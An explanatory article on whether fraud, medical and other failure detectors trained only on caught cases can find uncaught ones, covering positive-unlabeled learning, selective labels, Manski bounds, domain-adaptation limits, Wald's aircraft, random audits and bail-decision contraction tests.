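# Do detectors trained on caught failures find the failures nobody catches?

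## What a detector learns when only caught failures are labelled

Tax authorities, banks, hospitals and AI companies use automated detectors, programs that score each case and flag the ones most likely to be a fraud, an intrusion, an illness or misbehaviour by an AI system. Developers usually train a detector on cases that somebody has already found. If the undiscovered cases look much like the known ones, the detector will pick up many of them. But they may have escaped notice because they look different, in which case the detector may learn very little about them from the known cases.

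Greek tax records from 2023 include 550 firms in a regulated part of the energy market that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors established non-compliance at 37 of them. The other 513 are labelled zero, which can mean either that nobody inspected the firm or that an inspector found nothing. In *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on these labels, using each firm's trading figures, the alerts from its electronic monitoring system and three networks of links between firms. To test the model, they took the 37 firms one at a time, changed the firm's label to zero, refitted the whole model and checked where the firm ranked among the zeros. Of the 37 firms, 35 ranked in the top 37.

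That is a very good score, but it is based only on firms that inspectors had already caught, so the test could not include any other non-compliant firms. There is a little evidence from outside the test. The authority had independently reinspected two of the six zero-labelled firms that the model ranked highest, and it confirmed both as non-compliant. So the model did find failures that the records listed as zeros. But we can't tell from two firms at the top of the list how many non-compliant firms the model ranks near the bottom and rates as safe.

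### The terms

A *failure* is an event the detector should flag, such as a fraud, an attack, a tampered measurement or a lie. A *caught failure* is one that some existing process found, so a developer can label it and train on it. An *uncaught failure* is one that no existing process found, so it appears in the data either unlabelled or labelled "normal". The *selection mechanism* is whatever determines which cases people examine and which failures are found. In the Greek case, it includes the authority's choice of firms and the inspectors' skill.

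Three measures describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of failures that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, which is the score a case must reach to be flagged, and lowering it increases both. *AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating any of the three requires knowing which cases are failures, and this is not fully known when only caught failures are labelled.

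Training a detector on caught failures can work much better than modelling normal behaviour and flagging whatever departs from it. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple detector for faults in streams of sensor data and trained it on labelled past anomalies. On five benchmarks it matched or beat much more elaborate detectors that saw no labels, and its average score was 39% above that of the methods trained only on normal data. They tested it on later stretches of the same data, so the result covers only anomalies that the benchmarks' annotators had also managed to label.

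### Two kinds of incomplete labels

Sometimes every examined case gets a label, positive or negative, and unexamined cases get none. For example, doctors send only some patients with chest pain for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, so only those patients have a result. Machine-learning researchers call such data *selective labels*, and medical statisticians know a closely related problem as verification bias. The examined cases may be a poor guide to the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained heart models on examined patients and found that the models did well among such patients but worse than guessing among untested ones.

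In most data on fraud and misbehaviour, only the caught failures are labelled, and everything else is treated as normal. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for this situation, in which some of the positive cases (here, failures) have labels and none of the negative ones do. An unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that the labelling process did not select. Assembling the data carefully does not remove this ambiguity. Researchers on accounting fraud often pair each fraudulent company with a "legitimate" one of similar size and business, but *Mining Financial Statement Fraud* (2015) points out that they choose the legitimate company because there is no evidence of fraud, which does not guarantee that it is clean.

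A developer can turn selective labels into this thinner kind simply by writing zeros in the blanks. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe the practice in hospital data, where many projects define a patient without a test result as healthy. Write $y=1$ for a real failure and $t=1$ for a case that somebody examined. If the examination is perfect, the recorded label is

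$$\tilde{y} = y \cdot t,$$

which is zero when there is no failure and also zero when nobody looked. As long as the records keep $t$ as a separate column, the developer can still tell the examined negatives from the blanks. In the Greek data that distinction has gone. Even an inspected firm with a zero would not be certainly clean, since inspectors can miss things.

Fraud data can also lack labels for the cases a detector flags instead of the ones it misses. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which nobody verifies the flagged cases, while the ones let through eventually turn out to be fraud or not. This depends on somebody having a reason to complain later, such as a cardholder who finds a strange charge on a bill. Tax fraud has no equivalent of the cardholder, so uncaught cases can stay recorded as non-fraud permanently.

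### Escape by chance and escape by difference

A familiar kind of failure can go uncaught by chance, for example because the inspectors were busy that month or the auditor sampled a different invoice. Failures missed this way resemble the caught ones, so a detector trained on caught failures has a fair chance of finding them.

Other failures escape because they are *structurally different*, meaning that they arise in a different way and lack the features that the caught ones share. Two of the four highly ranked Greek firms that still awaited reinspection may be an example. Their own figures made non-compliance look less likely, and only their links to other firms raised their scores. Bourazas and colleagues note that this would fit a firm that misreports its figures, since a firm controls what it reports but lacks the same control over its links. It was not yet known whether either firm had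 broken the rules.

In most real datasets, the labelled cases are probably the more obvious ones. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, say that most data in which only caught cases are labelled has some selection bias, for instance because the labelled examples were easier to obtain or more clearly positive. For example, patients with worse symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, and so more likely to be diagnosed.

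A simulation can show how much the reason for a miss matters, because the experimenter knows which cases are truly failures. Bourazas and colleagues generated 400 artificial firms, 45 of them fraudulent, and hid 15 of the frauds among the firms labelled zero. In one version they chose the 15 at random. In the other, they were more likely to hide frauds whose own characteristics looked less suspicious. They repeated each version 100 times. The table gives the average AUROC for a model that used only the firms' own characteristics and for the full model, which also used a network of links.

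| Model | Which frauds | Hidden by chance | Least suspicious hidden first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own characteristics only | all 45 | 0.907 | 0.855 |
| Own characteristics only | the 15 hidden | 0.763 | 0.578 |
| With network links | all 45 | 0.948 | 0.906 |
| With network links | the 15 hidden | 0.854 | 0.721 |

The simpler model's score on the hidden frauds drops most of the way to chance, while its score on all 45 frauds barely changes. The overall score overstates the model's performance because 30 of the 45 are recorded frauds that it trained on. Network links reduce the drop because the rule for hiding frauds was based only on the firms' own characteristics and left the links unchanged. If an evader also disguised the links, they would presumably help less.

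### 93% on paper, 41% in fact

A made-up example with round numbers makes the mechanism explicit. Suppose there are 1,000 failures. Of these, 400 are noisy, and the existing process catches each with probability 0.75. The other 600 are quiet, and it catches each with probability 0.01. A developer trains a detector on the caught ones, and it ends up flagging 95% of noisy failures and 5% of quiet ones. (Assume that within each kind the caught and uncaught failures look alike to the detector.)

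| | Noisy | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Caught, so labelled | 300 | 6 | 306 |
| Uncaught | 100 | 594 | 694 |
| Labelled failures that the detector flags | 285 | 0.3 | 285.3 |
| All failures that the detector flags | 380 | 30 | 410 |

Recall is about 93% on the labelled failures (285.3 out of 306) and 41% on all failures (410 out of 1,000). The detector flags about 125, or 18%, of the 694 failures that nobody caught, which are the ones the developer would most like to find. Of those 125, 95 are noisy failures that escaped by chance.

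The detector treats each kind of failure in the same way in both calculations. Only the mixture changes. Bekker and Davis give the general rule: if $e(x)$ is the probability that the process catches a failure with features $x$, and $c$ is the share of all failures that it catches, then

$$f_{\text{labelled}}(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\, f_{\text{all}}(x),$$

where each $f$ describes how common failures with features $x$ are in the group concerned. For quiet failures $e(x)$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.306, so their share shrinks from 60% of all failures to about 2% of the labelled ones.

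The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest and test on the part set aside. That guards against a detector that has merely memorised its training examples. It is no help here. A random fifth of the 306 labelled failures contains about 60 noisy ones and one quiet one, so recall comes out near 93% again. Repeating the split gives the same answer on average, because every split draws on the same 306 cases. Nor does it help to collect ten times as many failures through the same process, which would only make the developer more confident of the wrong number. (Removing a whole kind of failure from training, a *held-out-type test*, is more searching, but somebody must have caught that kind first.)

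The problem is worse when a developer has to choose between detectors. Suppose a second detector flags the same 95% of noisy failures and 50% of quiet ones. Its true recall is 68%, which is 27 percentage points higher than the first detector's, but its recall on the labelled set is 94%, compared with 93% for the first. It also flags about 267 more uncaught failures, which all count as false alarms because the records list them as normal. A developer who trusts the labels could easily reject the better detector.

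Wrongly recorded normals do not always flatter a detector. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) works out what happens to AUROC when the caught failures are a fair sample of all failures and the comparison group is unlabelled. If a share $\alpha$ of that group are really failures, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \alpha/2}{1-\alpha}.$$

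The $\alpha/2$ is there because a labelled failure outranks a hidden one only half the time. With $\alpha$ at 10% and a measured value of 0.85, the true value is about 0.89, so the detector is somewhat better than measured. The large error in the made-up example comes from the skewed sample of caught failures, which this formula does not correct.

### Wald's aircraft

Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War, worked on a similar problem. The military could count the bullet holes in the planes that returned, but not in the planes that were shot down, which mattered most. In the popular story, the generals want to armour the places with the most holes and Wald tells them to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about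 what the military should do. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

The methods survive. Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of the memoranda from around 1943, contains a hypothetical mission on which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. There are 78 hits on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. But the engines make up 27% of the plane's surface and took only 19% of the recorded hits. Wald assumed that enemy fire strikes each part in proportion to its area, so the missing engine hits must be on the planes that went down. A plane in the example survives an average hit with probability 0.85. For an engine hit the figure is

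$$\frac{0.193}{0.269} \times 0.85 \approx 0.61,$$

so a hit on an engine brings the plane down with probability 0.39, against 0.05 for a hit on the fuselage.

The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about area, and Wald was clear that some such assumption was unavoidable. Suppose that every hit on the returning planes is in one area and none is in another. Perhaps the enemy never hits the second area, or perhaps every hit there is fatal. The returning planes fit both explanations equally well, and counting more of them would not settle it. Wald's solution was to learn where hits fall from another source, such as the known dispersion of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets. The developer with 306 labelled failures also needs outside information, in this case about how likely each kind of failure was to be caught.

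## When caught cases reveal the uncaught ones, and when they cannot

Outside information is necessary because two very different situations can produce the same records. Suppose a company handles equal numbers of domestic and foreign invoices. Its auditors have found fraud in 3% of each, and the remaining invoices are unlabelled. Either of the following situations would produce these records.

| | World 1: domestic | World 1: foreign | World 2: domestic | World 2: foreign |
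|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices that are fraudulent | 30% | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that auditors catch a fraud | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Invoices labelled as fraud | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Invoices with an uncaught fraud | 27% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

In World 1 all the uncaught frauds are domestic, and in World 2 they are all foreign. If the invoices contain no other information relevant to fraud, any training algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it must produce the same detector. Suppose the company can check half of the unlabelled invoices, and the detector picks a share $a$ of the domestic ones and $1-a$ of the foreign ones. It then finds a share $a$ of the uncaught frauds in World 1 and $1-a$ in World 2. In at least one world it finds no more than half of them, which is what tossing a coin for each invoice would find on average.

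More invoices would not help, because 3% of each group would still have labels. Statisticians say the location of the uncaught frauds is *not identified*, which means that more than one answer would fit even unlimited records. To choose between the worlds, the company needs an assumption about which frauds its auditors catch, or information that the records don't contain.

The same thing can happen with selective labels, where the records also include the normal cases that were examined. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only 25% of cases have a known outcome, half of those are failures, and all cases have the same features. One detector flags nothing and another flags everything. Each is wrong on half of the examined cases. If all the unexamined cases are normal, the detector that flags nothing is wrong on 12.5% of the whole population and the other is wrong on 87.5%.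 If all the unexamined cases are failures, the two figures swap. So the records aren't enough to tell even which of two opposite detectors is better.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

The examined cases do rule some things out. The economist Charles Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, considered outcomes that people observe selectively and showed that if an outcome has a known minimum and maximum, the missing values can only move the average so far. For failures the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. Write $y=1$ for a failure and $t=1$ for a case that somebody examined, as before. Then

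$$\Pr(y=1) = \Pr(y=1 \mid t=1)\Pr(t=1) + \Pr(y=1 \mid t=0)\Pr(t=0).$$

The records supply everything on the right except $\Pr(y=1 \mid t=0)$, the failure rate among unexamined cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If inspectors examined 10% of cases and 20% of those were failures, the lowest possible overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.02$$

and the highest is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.92.$$

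The overall failure rate therefore lies between 2% and 92%. This range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of cases went unexamined. Collecting more cases won't narrow the range if the same share of them is examined.

The same reasoning bounds a detector's recall, and the bounds can be just as wide. Take 1,000 cases, of which inspectors examined 100 and found 20 failures. Suppose a detector flags 16 of those 20 failures and 45 of the 900 unexamined cases. Its measured recall is 80%. If the 45 are all failures and the other 855 unexamined cases are all normal, its true recall is 61 out of 65, or 94%. If the 45 are all normal and the 855 are all failures, its true recall is 16 out of 875, or about 2%.

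Few people would believe that every unexamined case is a failure. Mansouri expresses that kind of judgement as a limit, $\Gamma$, which is the largest factor by which the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure) may differ between examined and unexamined cases with the same features. In the example where 10% of cases are examined and 20% of those fail, the limit gives the following ranges.

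| Assumption about the unexamined cases | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 92% |
| Odds within a factor of 5 of the examined cases | 6% to 52% |
| Odds within a factor of 2 | 12% to 32% |
| Same odds | 20% |

An analyst cannot get $\Gamma$ from the records alone and needs either knowledge of how the inspectors choose cases or extra outcome data. But the analyst can still find out how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, did this for loan applications at a large Australian bank, which knew about defaults only among people who had taken out a loan. An analysis that ignored hidden differences between borrowers and other applicants suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues then calculated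 how large those hidden differences would have to be for there to be no gap in accuracy, so that people who know the bank can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

Conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more, a trade-off that Manski (2003) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The last row of the table gives a single number only because it relies on the strongest assumption.

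### What a classifier learns from caught failures alone

When the records label only caught failures, the bounds are wider still, because cases that were examined and found normal look the same as cases nobody examined. Of the 550 Greek energy firms, 37 were labelled non-compliant, so from the labels alone we can conclude only that between 7% and 100% of the firms were non-compliant.

A classifier trained on such data treats every unlabelled case as normal, so it learns to predict the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ instead of the failure $y$. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a case with features $x$ is a failure, and let $e(x)$ again be the chance that the existing process catches such a failure. Assume also that nobody labels a normal case as a failure. As *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives in a few lines,

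$$\Pr(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = \underbrace{\Pr(\tilde{y}=1 \mid y=1, x)}_{e(x)}\,p(x) + \underbrace{\Pr(\tilde{y}=1 \mid y=0, x)}_{0}\,(1-p(x)) = e(x)\,p(x).$$

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the classifier's score converges to this product, and the two factors never appear separately. Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that swapping the two factors, or doubling one and halving the other, leaves the model's fit to the labels unchanged. The invoices are an example, since $0.3 \times 0.1$ and $0.03 \times 1$ both equal 0.03.

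Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found that the product is still useful if the process catches every kind of failure at the same rate, so that $e(x) = c$ for all $x$. They call such labelled failures "selected completely at random". The score is then $c\,p(x)$, a constant multiple of the true chance of failure. All the scores are too low, but they are in the right order, so an inspector who works down the list from the top checks the most likely failures first.

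Dividing the scores by $c$ recovers the actual probabilities. Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ as the average score of labelled failures that the classifier did not train on. In an artificial dataset with 500 failures, 20% of them labelled, and 1,000 normal cases, 20 such failures gave an estimate of 0.193, against a true value of 0.2. Estimating $c$ this way also assumes that the labelled cases have features that only failures have, so that $p(x)=1$ for each of them. Without such an assumption, few labels could mean either few failures or a low catch rate.

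If $e$ varies, even the order can be wrong. Compare two kinds of case.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, $p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a failure is caught, $e$ | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Classifier's score, $ep$ | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| Uncaught failures per 1,000 cases | 882 | 40 |

A case of kind A is nine times as likely to be a failure as a case of kind B, but the classifier gives it less than a third of the score. Anyone who investigates the highest scores first will start with kind B, where only about 4% of the unlabelled cases are failures, rather than kind A, where about 90% are. The classifier ranks two kinds in the wrong order whenever the kind less likely to fail has the higher catch rate and the catch rates differ by a larger factor than the chances of failure.

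So uneven catching does not always spoil the ranking. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which failures that look more like normal cases are less likely to get a label. If $e$ always rises with $p$, their product does too, and the order stays the same. This helps when the caught failures are simply the more obvious ones. However, a correct ranking by $p$ may still put many uncaught failures near the bottom. In the simulation with artificial Greek firms, the hidden frauds were disproportionately the ones that looked honest, and even a perfect ranking based on the same features would place such firms below many others.

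### Labels missing at random, with overlap

Most corrections for selective labels rest on a pair of assumptions. One is that the labels are *missing at random* given the features: among cases with the same recorded features, the examined and the unexamined ones fail equally often,

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x, t=1) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x, t=0).$$

The other is *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being examined. Its strict form requires a number $\delta > 0$ such that $\Pr(t=1 \mid x) \ge \delta$ for every $x$. Together, the two conditions identify the chance of failure for every kind of case.

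Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 of 10,000 cases and find 200 failures, which is again 10% and 20%. Of 2,000 suspicious-looking cases they examined 800 and found 192 failures, and of 8,000 ordinary-looking ones they examined 200 and found 8. An analyst can reweight the examined cases so that they represent everybody. Each examined suspicious case stands for 2.5 cases and each examined ordinary case stands for 40. The estimated number of failures is

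$$192 \times 2.5 + 8 \times 40 = 480 + 320 = 800,$$

so the overall failure rate is 8%, well below the 20% among examined cases. The same weights can be used in training, where they make the detector pay more attention to ordinary-looking cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists this weighting among the standard remedies, along with predicting the missing outcomes from the features and with methods that combine the two.

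But inspectors often know things that aren't in the records. If they picked the 200 ordinary-looking cases because of tips, those cases probably fail more often than the other 7,800, which would make 8% too high. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains at best a range of possible answers when a decision-maker sees more than the recorded features. The records won't reveal the problem. Manski notes that no data can refute the assumption that labels are missing at random, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

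For data with only caught failures labelled, the corresponding assumption is that $e$ depends on the recorded features and nothing else. If a developer knows $e(x)$ and it is never zero, each labelled failure can stand for $1/e(x)$ failures. This works on the made-up detector with 93% recall on paper. The process caught 300 noisy failures at a rate of 0.75 and 6 quiet ones at a rate of 0.01, and

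$$\frac{300}{0.75} + \frac{6}{0.01} = 400 + 600 = 1{,}000.$$

During training, Bekker and colleagues also correct for the uncaught failures that appear as normal in the data. They give each labelled failure a weight of $1/e$ and add a copy of it, labelled normal, with the negative weight $1 - 1/e$. On average, these copies cancel the effect of counting uncaught failures as normal.

The correction is only as accurate as the value of $e$, though. A developer who thinks the process catches quiet failures at a rate of 0.02 will estimate 300 of them instead of 600. The estimate also varies by chance, since the number of quiet failures caught will typically vary by two or three, and each additional catch raises the estimate by 100.

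Bekker and colleagues show that learning is still possible when $e$ is unknown, if catching depends on only some of the features. For example, a doctor's decision to test may depend on age and symptoms but not on a blood marker that a laboratory measured later. Patients with the same age and symptoms then have the same $e$, so Elkan and Noto's method works within each such group, given a further assumption for estimating $c$.

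Weng and Engelhard tested how much this restriction matters on 4,000 simulated patients. Two features determined who had the condition, and two others determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. Half of the affected patients were still undiagnosed when the study ended. A model that could use all four features for both $e$ and $p$ failed completely. When they limited $e$ to the two features that affected diagnosis, the same kind of model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. To apply this restriction to real data, a developer would have to know which features affect diagnosis.

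They also tested models that use the time of each diagnosis, which can make up for not knowing the right features. This is guaranteed to work only if the study lasts long enough for every true case to be discovered. That may be a reasonable assumption for a disease that eventually produces symptoms, but not for tax fraud that is never detected.

### Where nobody looks

Reweighting fails when overlap is zero. Suppose the inspectors had examined none of the 8,000 ordinary-looking cases. The required weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no examined case to apply it to. The suspicious-looking cases still account for an estimated 480 failures, but the ordinary ones could contain anywhere from none to 8,000, so the overall rate is between 5% and 85%. A detector trained on the suspicious cases will still score every ordinary case, but it does so by extending a pattern to cases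 that have no labels to confirm or contradict it.

Zero overlap is common when cases have many features. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) says that training data typically fails to cover the target cases in the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning, and that weighting has a large variance even where it applies. With hundreds of features, almost every new case differs somehow from every labelled one, and a developer has to decide which differences matter.

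Could a cleverer algorithm do better by studying the unlabelled cases? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, worked this out for a learner that receives labelled cases from one population and unlabelled cases from another, and then has to classify the unlabelled population. (Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Here the labelled population would be the examined cases.) They looked at three assumptions:

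- *Covariate shift*: a case with given features has the same chance of failure in both populations.
- *Similar populations*: the features have nearly the same distribution in both, as far as the kind of rule that the learner uses can distinguish them.
- *A common rule*: some single rule of that kind makes few errors on both populations.

Earlier work had shown that similar populations and a common rule are together enough for learning to transfer to new cases. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Without a guarantee of both conditions, for any algorithm and any number of examples, some labelling of the new cases gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of them wrong.

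The proof uses another pair of worlds. For example, suppose the labelled cases are all normal and lie at the odd-numbered points on a line, while the new cases lie at the even-numbered points. Every stretch of the line contains about the same share of each population, so the two look alike. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point belongs to both. But the new cases are all normal in one world and all failures in the other, and the training data are the same in both. Any algorithm's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%.

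They also show that reweighting can make a good detector bad. Suppose each case has a position between 0 and 1, and the detector flags everything below a threshold. The labelled cases are spread evenly, and all are failures except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are normal. The new cases are all above 0.9. Without reweighting, the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of the labelled cases and flags none of the new ones. Reweighting towards the region above 0.9 moves the threshold to 1, so the detector flags all the new cases. This cuts its error on them from 100% to zero if they are failures, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are normal.

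In the second version, labels are not missing at random, since labelled and new cases at the same position have different outcomes. But Ben-David and colleagues can remove that conflict by interleaving the two populations, as in the odd-and-even example, and the reweighted detector still fails. They add that giving every excluded point a tiny probability would not change this. In practice, then, it helps little that inspectors could have examined a certain kind of case if the chance was so small that the data contain none.

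Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible cases grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled, and therefore easier to collect.

### A feature that caught and uncaught failures share

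Uncaught failures may look different from caught ones overall but share the feature that distinguishes failures from normal cases. For example, if every payment fraud, however well disguised, sent money to a recently opened account, and honest payments rarely did, a detector based on account age would find even kinds of fraud that nobody had ever caught.

The exact requirement is that missing at random and overlap hold for a summary $\varphi(x)$ of the features rather than all of them. Examined and unexamined cases with the same $\varphi$ must fail equally often, and inspectors must have examined some cases at every value of $\varphi$. Both conditions can hold when $\varphi$ is the age of the account, even if no inspector has ever examined a foreign invoice. When only caught failures have labels, a sufficient condition is that caught and uncaught failures have the same distribution of $\varphi$.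 Failures are then caught at the same rate at every value of $\varphi$, and Elkan and Noto's ranking result applies.

Such a feature helps only if the detector uses it. Suppose that all the caught frauds involved a new account and a misspelled supplier name. A rule based on either one would fit the labels equally well, but only the rule based on the account would find a fraudster who used a new account and spelled the name correctly. Ben-David and colleagues' result for populations that differ covers this situation, where a rule that works on both populations exists but no algorithm can be sure of finding it from the available labels. Somebody has to know which feature the caught and uncaught cases share, perhaps because the failure cannot happen without it. Tampering with a measurement, for instance, may leave the same kind of trace whether or not it succeeds.

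A related outcome that is observed for everyone can serve a similar purpose. Lenders don't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, but they may see whether the same person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds from such a proxy by assuming that it agrees with the true outcome equally often in examined and unexamined cases. If it agrees in 90% of examined cases, and 5% of unexamined cases have a bad proxy outcome, the failure rate among the unexamined cases must be between 5% and 15%. Without the proxy, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

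### Chance variation and random audits

Sometimes chance partly determines whether anyone examines a case. For example, an office may assign files to inspectors at random, and some inspectors may open many more of their files than others. Each inspector's assigned files are then a fair sample of all files, so Manski's bounds can be calculated separately for each inspector, and the true value must lie within all of them.

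Suppose a lenient inspector examines 10% of the files assigned to them and finds failures in 2% of all the files assigned. The other 90% are unknown, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. A stricter inspector examines 60% and finds failures in 9% of all the files assigned, which gives a range of 9% to 49%. Since both ranges describe the same population, the overall rate is between 9% and 49%. The range narrows as the strictest inspector examines a larger share of files.

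This also assumes that the assignment is unrelated to whether a file contains a failure (at least among files with the same features), and that the inspector affects only whether a failure is discovered, not whether it happens. Unlike the missing-at-random assumption, this one can be contradicted by the data. If one inspector's range were 2% to 10% and another's were 15% to 40%, no failure rate would fit both, and something would have to be wrong with the assignment or the records.

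In a random audit, labels are missing at random and overlap holds by design, provided that chance alone decides which cases auditors examine and every case has a known chance above zero of being picked. Before an audit, the failure rate among the 8,000 ordinary-looking cases that nobody had examined could be anything. If auditors pick 400 of them at random and find 12 failures, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 5%.

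The remaining assumption is that the auditors recognise a failure when they see one. If they use the same checklist that let the quiet failures through, a random sample only measures how often that checklist would have raised an alarm. If they miss half of the failures, the true rate is about 6%. Random audits also need large samples when failures are rare. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, 400 audits will almost certainly find none. Even the 12 failures in the example are few to train on, although they would give a fair but rough test of a detector's recall.

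An auditor with a small budget can learn more by choosing cases deliberately. Mansouri scores each hidden case by how uncertain its outcome is and how much that outcome would change the assessment of the detector, divided by the cost of finding out. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in order of score removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random. These figures assume that the hidden outcomes differ from the known ones by no more than the limit $\Gamma$. If they differ by more, the scores may steer auditors away from the cases that would have revealed this, whereas a random audit does not depend on any such limit.

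### Built-in tendencies to generalise

The impossibility results allow for every possible way of labelling the unseen cases, but real failures follow less arbitrary patterns. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, which they attribute to similarities between the populations. On this view, a real detector may do better than guessing because its *inductive bias*, the tendency to fit some patterns rather than others, favours the labellings that actually occur.

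Bekker and Davis describe two assumptions that are common in methods for learning from caught failures: similar cases tend to have the same label, and some rule cleanly separates failures from normal cases. If the uncaught failures closely resemble the caught ones, a detector built on these assumptions will find many of them, even where no labelled case matches exactly. The argument from two worlds shows that a detector's success on structurally different failures does not come from the labels, but it does not show that the detector will fail.

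The same preferences can do harm. Many methods begin by searching the unlabelled data for "reliable negatives", cases so unlike the labelled failures that the methods treat them as normal. One method that Bekker and Davis survey finds features that are more common among the labelled failures than in the rest of the data, treats every case with none of these features as normal, and trains a classifier on the result. A failure that arises in an entirely different way may also have none of these features, so the method would train the classifier to classify it as normal, with more confidence than if the case had stayed unlabelled.

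Whether a given tendency helps depends on why the uncaught failures escaped. Suppose a detector treats invoices as similar when their amounts are similar. This helps if the uncaught frauds escaped by chance, because their amounts will be much like those of the caught ones. If the fraudsters knew that auditors look at large amounts and split their invoices into small ones, the same tendency leads the detector to the wrong cases. The algorithm and the labelled data could be the same in both cases, so a developer can tell which one applies only from evidence about the uncaught failures themselves, from a random audit or at least from a kind of failure kept out of training. A good result for invoices is little evidence that the same approach will work for network attacks.

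## Bail decisions and medical tests, where only some outcomes are seen

Courts and hospitals usually record whom they released or tested, so a missing outcome is left as unknown instead of being counted as a negative. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the people released or tested. Researchers in both fields have also found ways to check a model on some of the people whose outcomes would normally stay hidden.

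Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Releasing a defendant reveals the outcome, as inspecting a firm does in tax data. Jailed defendants can't miss their court date, so nobody learns whether they would have. Because judges release the people they consider safe, the jailed defendants are probably riskier than the released ones. Medical testing differs because doctors test the people they worry about, so the untested patients are probably healthier than the tested ones.

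Judges also see things that the data omit, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Suppose they release people with many missed court dates only when they seem unusually reliable in person. A model trained only on the written records and outcomes of released defendants will then underestimate the risk of other people with similar records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes this as a general difficulty, since the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

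### Contraction

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and proposed a test, *contraction*, that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each hear 1,000 similar cases, with one releasing more defendants than the other.

1. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 140 of them fail to appear.
2. The model ranks those 900 by risk. The analyst removes the 100 riskiest, as if the judge had jailed them too. Suppose 45 of these 100 had failed to appear.
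3. That leaves 800 released defendants and 95 failures.
4. The stricter judge also released 800 defendants, and 115 of them failed to appear.

With the same number of people in jail, combining the lenient judge's decisions with the model's results in 95 failures, compared with 115 under the stricter judge. The analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the additional people to jail are chosen only from those the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record.

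For the comparison to be fair, the two judges must receive similar defendants, which is roughly true if courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If the lenient judge had easier cases, the model would get credit for them. The judges must also differ in leniency, or there would be nobody for the model to remove from the lenient judge's releases. And the lenient judge must not be unusually good at reading defendants in person. The 95 failures depend on which 100 defendants that judge jailed as well as on the model's choices, so a talented judge could make a mediocre model look good.

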